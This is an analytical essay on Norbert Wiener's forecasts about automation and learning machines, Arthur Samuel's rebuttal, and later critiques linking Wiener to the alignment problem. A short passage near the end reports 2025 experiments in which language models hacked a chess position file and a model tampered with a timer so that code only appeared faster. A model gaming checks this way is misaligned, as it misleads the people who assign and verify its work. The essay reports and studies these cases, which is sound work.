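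The estimate of ten to twenty years was reasonable for the tools. A Texaco refinery in Texas was using a digital computer to control part of its process by 1959, and General Motors began using an industrial robot in 1961. But the factory without employees was much further off. Samuel observed in 1981 that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realized.

The mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not occur. About 25% of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but by the government's figures the rate averaged 5.3% in 1950, 5.5% in 1960 and 4.9% in 1970. The highest annual average since then has been 9.7%, in 1982. The monthly rate reached 14.8% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, but soon fell. Gulick's forecast also did badly, since American factories employed more people in 1960 than in 1950. Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, is correct that Wiener's prediction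 failed, although he misdates the letter to Reuther to 1948.

Wiener thought events had proved him right. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become a vital difficulty of modern society. Machines had certainly put some people out of work, but the American unemployment rate that year was 5.2%.

Some later writers have tried to defend the forecast. Noble pointed to Canada, where average unemployment rose from 2.7% in the 1940s to 9.3% in the 1980s as computers spread. But the Canadian rate fell below 6% in 2019, when computers were far more common. In Technology and Society, Conway and Siegelman argued in the mid-2010s that the trend was moving towards what Wiener had predicted, and cited research finding that automation was destroying jobs faster than it created them. American unemployment then fell to 3.5% by late 2019.

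Wiener was closer to right about routine factory work. Manufacturing provided roughly 30% of American jobs outside farming in 1950 and about 8% in 2025, though foreign competition also contributed to the decline. Most people who would once have done that work found other jobs, a possibility his argument had left out. Automation could also harm workers who kept their jobs. Heims cites Noble's finding that automatic machine tools removed much of the skill from machinists' work.

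Research on recent AI gives mixed results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The American result fits Wiener's mechanism, since beginners often do the more routine part of a job, but it is far smaller than the effect he forecast, and American unemployment stayed below 5% throughout 2025.

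Wiener is also an odd forerunner of today's "doomers" when it comes to automation. The essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* notes that Yudkowsky has argued against Wiener's position on jobs.

### Pinker's and Lloyd's assessments

Pinker finds parts of *The Human Use of Human Beings* at odds with the book's faith in social feedback. He places them in a genre he calls "tech prophecy", after the Old Testament prophets who threatened a decadent people with catastrophe. Besides the accident statistics, he cites the history of political repression. He argues that if technology drove repression, Western countries should have become steadily less free. But European governments jailed and guillotined thinkers in the age of quill pens, and today the most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. He concludes that people should watch laws and norms rather than machines.

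Wiener would have agreed with much of this. In the 1954 edition he wrote that the danger came from "what man makes of" the machine, and he described automatic machines as helpless by themselves but useful to people who want to control others. Warnings are also part of the social feedback that Pinker relies on, and a society loses some of that feedback if people may not warn of a harm until it is visible. The managers who impressed Wiener were responding to such warnings.

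This answers the charge of inconsistency but does not make the warnings accurate. A false alarm can lead a society to correct an error it has not made. Pinker says, for example, that panic about terrorist weapons pushed governments into ineffective surveillance. If Reuther had believed the unemployment forecast and successfully suppressed the technology, American workers would have given up cheaper goods to avoid a depression that never came.

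The physicist Lloyd (2019), in *Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*, calls Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". In the version for Slate, *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, he credits Wiener with seeing that information would be central to complex systems and with raising questions about people and machines that still matter. He says Wiener was optimistic about computers themselves but pessimistic about what authoritarian governments would do with them.

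Lloyd thinks Wiener was wrong to extend cybernetics to society, where Lloyd finds few useful results, and that he underestimated how hard it would be to connect artificial limbs to nerves. Wiener also failed to foresee how cheap and powerful computers would become. Lloyd slightly overstates this error. He writes that Wiener expected prices to fall only to tens of thousands of dollars, but in the 1954 edition Wiener suggested a few thousand for a small factory machine.

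Lloyd concludes from these mistakes that people should be skeptical of predictions that computers will soon surpass human beings. Wiener's record only weakly supports that conclusion, because although he was too optimistic about artificial limbs and too pessimistic about jobs, he greatly underestimated computers.

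## The 1960 paper on learning machines and Arthur Samuel's reply

Wiener's forecasts about factories concerned machines that carried out instructions. By the end of the 1950s he was also worried about learning machines, his term for machines that change how they act based on their past results. He lectured on them in Chicago on December 27, 1959, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* printed an adapted version of the lecture on May 6, 1960.

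In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He entirely rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People inferred from this belief that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, so they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might come to rule mankind.

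Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build if they have enough time. But they may understand it too late to be of use, after the machine has finished its task. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react.

Freethink's article says Wiener opened the speech by noting that Butler's predictions had not come true. In the printed version, he complained that people had rejected those predictions for a bad reason.

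### The checkers program

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers, which Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. In tic-tac-toe a player can work out every possible continuation, but checkers has far too many. The program therefore relied on rough signs of a good position, as people do:

1. It scored each legal move on features such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board.
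2. It multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results.
3. It played the move with the highest total.
4. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to favor the kinds of position that had led to wins.

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gave 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as two possible weightings of command, mobility and pieces. Suppose, with invented scores, that move A earns 2 for command and nothing else, while move B earns 1 for command, 1 for mobility and 2 for pieces. Under the first weighting, B wins by 21 to 18. Under the second, A wins by 20 to 17, so a program that changed from the first weighting to the second would switch from B to A, although nobody had told it to prefer A.

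Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape" from their maker's completely effective control. This was an overstatement, because a program can beat its maker at checkers and still be under his control. Samuel had chosen the features his program considered and could switch it off. Wiener later added that Samuel was no expert at checkers and, after some instruction and practice, could beat his program again.

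Wiener also exaggerated how well the programs played. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) quotes an essay in which Wiener said that checkers programs were already better than a master up to the end game. In *God & Golem, Inc.* he said only that Samuel's program might begin to approach master level with further work. Papert was defending AI research against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought Wiener too enthusiastic about machines and had cited his praise of chess programs as an example of the field's boasting. Wiener went on to say, in a sentence Dreyfus left out, that the programs could also "go very wrong and commit absurdities".

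Wiener was more careful about the future of chess. Friends told him that a machine would play at master level in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own prediction. The chess computer Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, 23 years after the paper.

### The war game and the clever slave

Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. A checkers program can learn from many real games, but no machine could learn from many nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive them. Designers would have to train the machine on a war game and write rules for who wins. If those rules gave points for destroying enemy bases and took none away for losing one's own cities, the machine might choose a policy that won on points but destroyed its own country. Freethink quotes Wiener's phrase "nominal victory on points"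 in its account of his 1949 essay, but the phrase comes from the 1960 paper.

The worry about time was realistic. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, explains that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they passed the point of no return. With missiles, he had a few minutes to decide and could not call them back. Wiener had less reason to think governments would leave the decision to a learning machine. In 1964 he wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea, but a lack of contrary evidence does not show that they were.

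He then compared the problem with slavery. He thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel, because an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. He imagined a Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman and ended up directing his owner. Wiener wrote that if machines kept becoming more capable, the catastrophe Butler had foreseen, "the dominance of the machine", would come nearer and nearer.

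This passage supports the doomer label better than anything else in the paper, because the danger it describes grows with the machines' abilities, whoever owns them. But the argument is weak, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any. Part of the comparison works even if machines have no wishes, since a master who depends on advice he cannot check is no longer fully in charge, however loyal the adviser. Freethink quotes the passage but omits the next paragraph, where Wiener wrote that for a long time the brain would remain better than the machine at some level of reasoning, though that level might keep rising.

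### The bottle factory

Wiener's main argument was that to prevent a disaster, people need both the power to stop a machine and the feedback to know when to stop it. Without that feedback, they are like the patients in his early work on the subject who cannot sense where their limbs are.

Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. The factory may bankrupt him with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day at a cost of 5 cents each and sells 6,000, leaving 4,000 unsold every day.

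- If the owner first checks after 180 days, he finds 720,000 unsold bottles, which cost him $36,000.
- If he checks after a week, he finds 28,000, which cost him $1,400.

The loss is the daily surplus times the number of days before he checks times the cost of a bottle. He can reduce it without getting rid of the machine, either by checking sooner or by giving the factory a better goal, such as matching last week's sales and keeping a small reserve. But a faster machine needs more frequent checks. If the surplus grew a thousand times faster, he would have to check about every ten minutes to keep the loss to $1,400.

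Checking does not help if the first mistake is irreversible, as it would be with a missile. Wiener wrote that when a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot intervene, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

He found the same lesson in old stories about magic, as he had in "The Machine Age". In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy orders a broom to fetch water, does not know how to stop it, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation when machinery at a factory kills his son. Wiener's third story, about a fisherman who frees a genie from a jar, does not fit. The danger comes from the genie's vow to kill the fisherman, not from a badly worded wish, and Wiener's other examples involve no such malice.

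At the end of the paper Wiener described science as a process so long that 50 years of it are like a day in one person's life. A scientist can see only a small part of where it is going. Wiener accepted that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he called it naive to assume that people always gain by using new powers faster. He asked people to use the full strength of their imagination to examine where those powers might lead, but he did not ask anyone to stop the research.

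### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and that apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Anyone who thought otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

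Samuel took machine intelligence seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called it "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and thought that people should delegate some perplexing problems to machines. He and Wiener disagreed about originality, will and the speed of correction, and these disagreements are easier to judge separately.

Wiener addressed the objection about originality in *God & Golem, Inc.* He agreed that in one sense the designer had built in all of the checkers program's intelligence, but denied that Samuel had foreseen all its habits. If Samuel had, Wiener argued, he could have beaten it easily. That does not quite follow, because a program can use a method its author understands completely and still win by calculating further ahead than he can. Wiener's warning assumes only that the author cannot predict everything the program will do, which is true in either case.

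Samuel was more convincing about will, at least for the machines of 1960. His remark about magic would not have troubled Wiener, who had long explained purpose in people and machines in the same terms. But the bottle factory has no will, yet it ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do. Samuel's point even strengthens the warning, because a machine whose intentions come entirely from its programmer has no separate judgement with which to correct a badly chosen goal. Only Wiener's remark about the dominance of the machine seems to require a machine with wishes of its own.

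Even there, Wiener usually blamed people. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked him whether computers might someday get the upper hand. He said there was definitely a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

The problem of speed remains whether Wiener or Samuel was right about machines having a will. An owner who knows that he gave the instructions himself may still discover the damage too late. Wiener's main argument therefore depends on machines being hard to predict and hard to correct in time, but not on their having a will.

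Samuel returned to the subject in a computer file dated March 3, 1981, where he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He called it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers would contribute so much to human progress. Samuel was right about the benefits, and two decades without a disaster of the kind Wiener described were evidence against the idea that one was imminent.

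But Samuel also thought that Wiener had been calm in "The Future of Automatic Machinery" partly because he expected computers to remain severely limited. Samuel described how far they had outgrown those limits, with chips that would soon hold a million circuit elements in a square centimeter. If Wiener's calm depended on weak computers, their growing power gave him reason to worry more. Also, most computers in 1981 stored and processed information by fixed rules, so their good record was weak evidence about machines that learn.

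### The alignment problem

Wiener described what researchers now call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a machine pursue what people want and not merely what they specified. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) credits him with starting the concern. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi say more cautiously that he articulated a version of it. Their shortened quotation of his famous sentence keeps his point about purpose but omits the words about action too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, which give half of his reason for insisting on that point.

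Gabriel and Ghazavi also observe that technical work on alignment is mostly about one person with one machine, and they want more attention to the values of whole societies. Wiener's paper has the same gap. He wrote of the purpose "we" desire, but in the bottle factory the purpose is the owner's, and his workers might want something else.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that people can state their objectives completely and correctly, which Wiener's sentence seems to require. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that the machines defer to people and are easier to control. In the bottle factory, such a controller would ask the owner about the growing pile of bottles instead of assuming that he wants more.

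In experiments from 2025, trained models satisfied a measure without achieving its purpose. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, told language models to beat a much stronger chess program. Some tried to do so by altering the file that recorded the position. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked a model to make a program run faster. The model tampered with the timer, so the program only appeared faster. Wiener had assumed that a machine designed to win would at least follow the rules.

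Samuel could fairly reply that people had chosen the measures. But he also wrote that a machine cannot act until someone has told it how to proceed, and nobody had told these models to change a file or a timer. The results favor Wiener on originality and on the importance of the purpose a machine is given, but they do not settle whether such models have anything like a will. They also do not show that correction must come too late, since the researchers found the cheating by examining what the models had done.

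### *God & Golem, Inc.*

In *God & Golem, Inc.*, a short book about cybernetics and religion, Wiener described how people and computers should work together. "Render unto man the things which are man's", he wrote, and leave to the computer what belongs to the computer. He thought computers were faster and more uniform, while people were better at handling vague ideas. He wanted research on systems that combine the two, without a "mechanical or antimechanical" bias. He opposed people who saw only blasphemy and degradation in mechanical aids to thought, which is hard to reconcile with calling him a technophobe.

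Wiener suggested that a translating machine could learn from a human expert, who would correct it as a teacher corrects a pupil. One test was to have one machine translate an English text into Danish and another translate it back, then see whether a reader could recognize the original. He thought a medical machine could pick out signs that a doctor might use, but warned that a machine making diagnoses by a fixed policy, without a doctor, would sooner or later kill many patients. He was right that translating machines would improve by learning, but he underestimated them when he said the best anyone could hope for was help for an expert translator. Programs now translate a great deal of text that no expert checks.

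Wiener also wanted people to be able to intervene. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automobile to steer itself by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree. He thought fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, were useful against known dangers but of very little value against ones nobody had recognized.

Wiener was harshest about "gadget worshipers", engineers and organizers who admire machines because they are impatient with human limits. They like subordinates that never talk back or question an order. Wiener suspected that they also want to avoid responsibility for terrible decisions by leaving them to a device that seems objective. He expected the official who pushed the button in "the next (and last) atomic war" to ease his conscience in this way. He found such people under both capitalism and communism,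 and called it a sin to use automation for personal profit or nuclear war. But he considered the study of automata a legitimate part of human curiosity, and thought that people dull their intelligence when they set fixed limits to their curiosity.

The phrase about the last atomic war is as gloomy as anything his critics quote. Yet in the same book Wiener named overpopulation, not machines, as "by far the most serious danger" facing mankind at the time. He also wrote that "the future offers very little hope", but he was referring to people who expect mechanical slaves to let them rest from thinking. He thought the machines might well help people, but only by making "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence".
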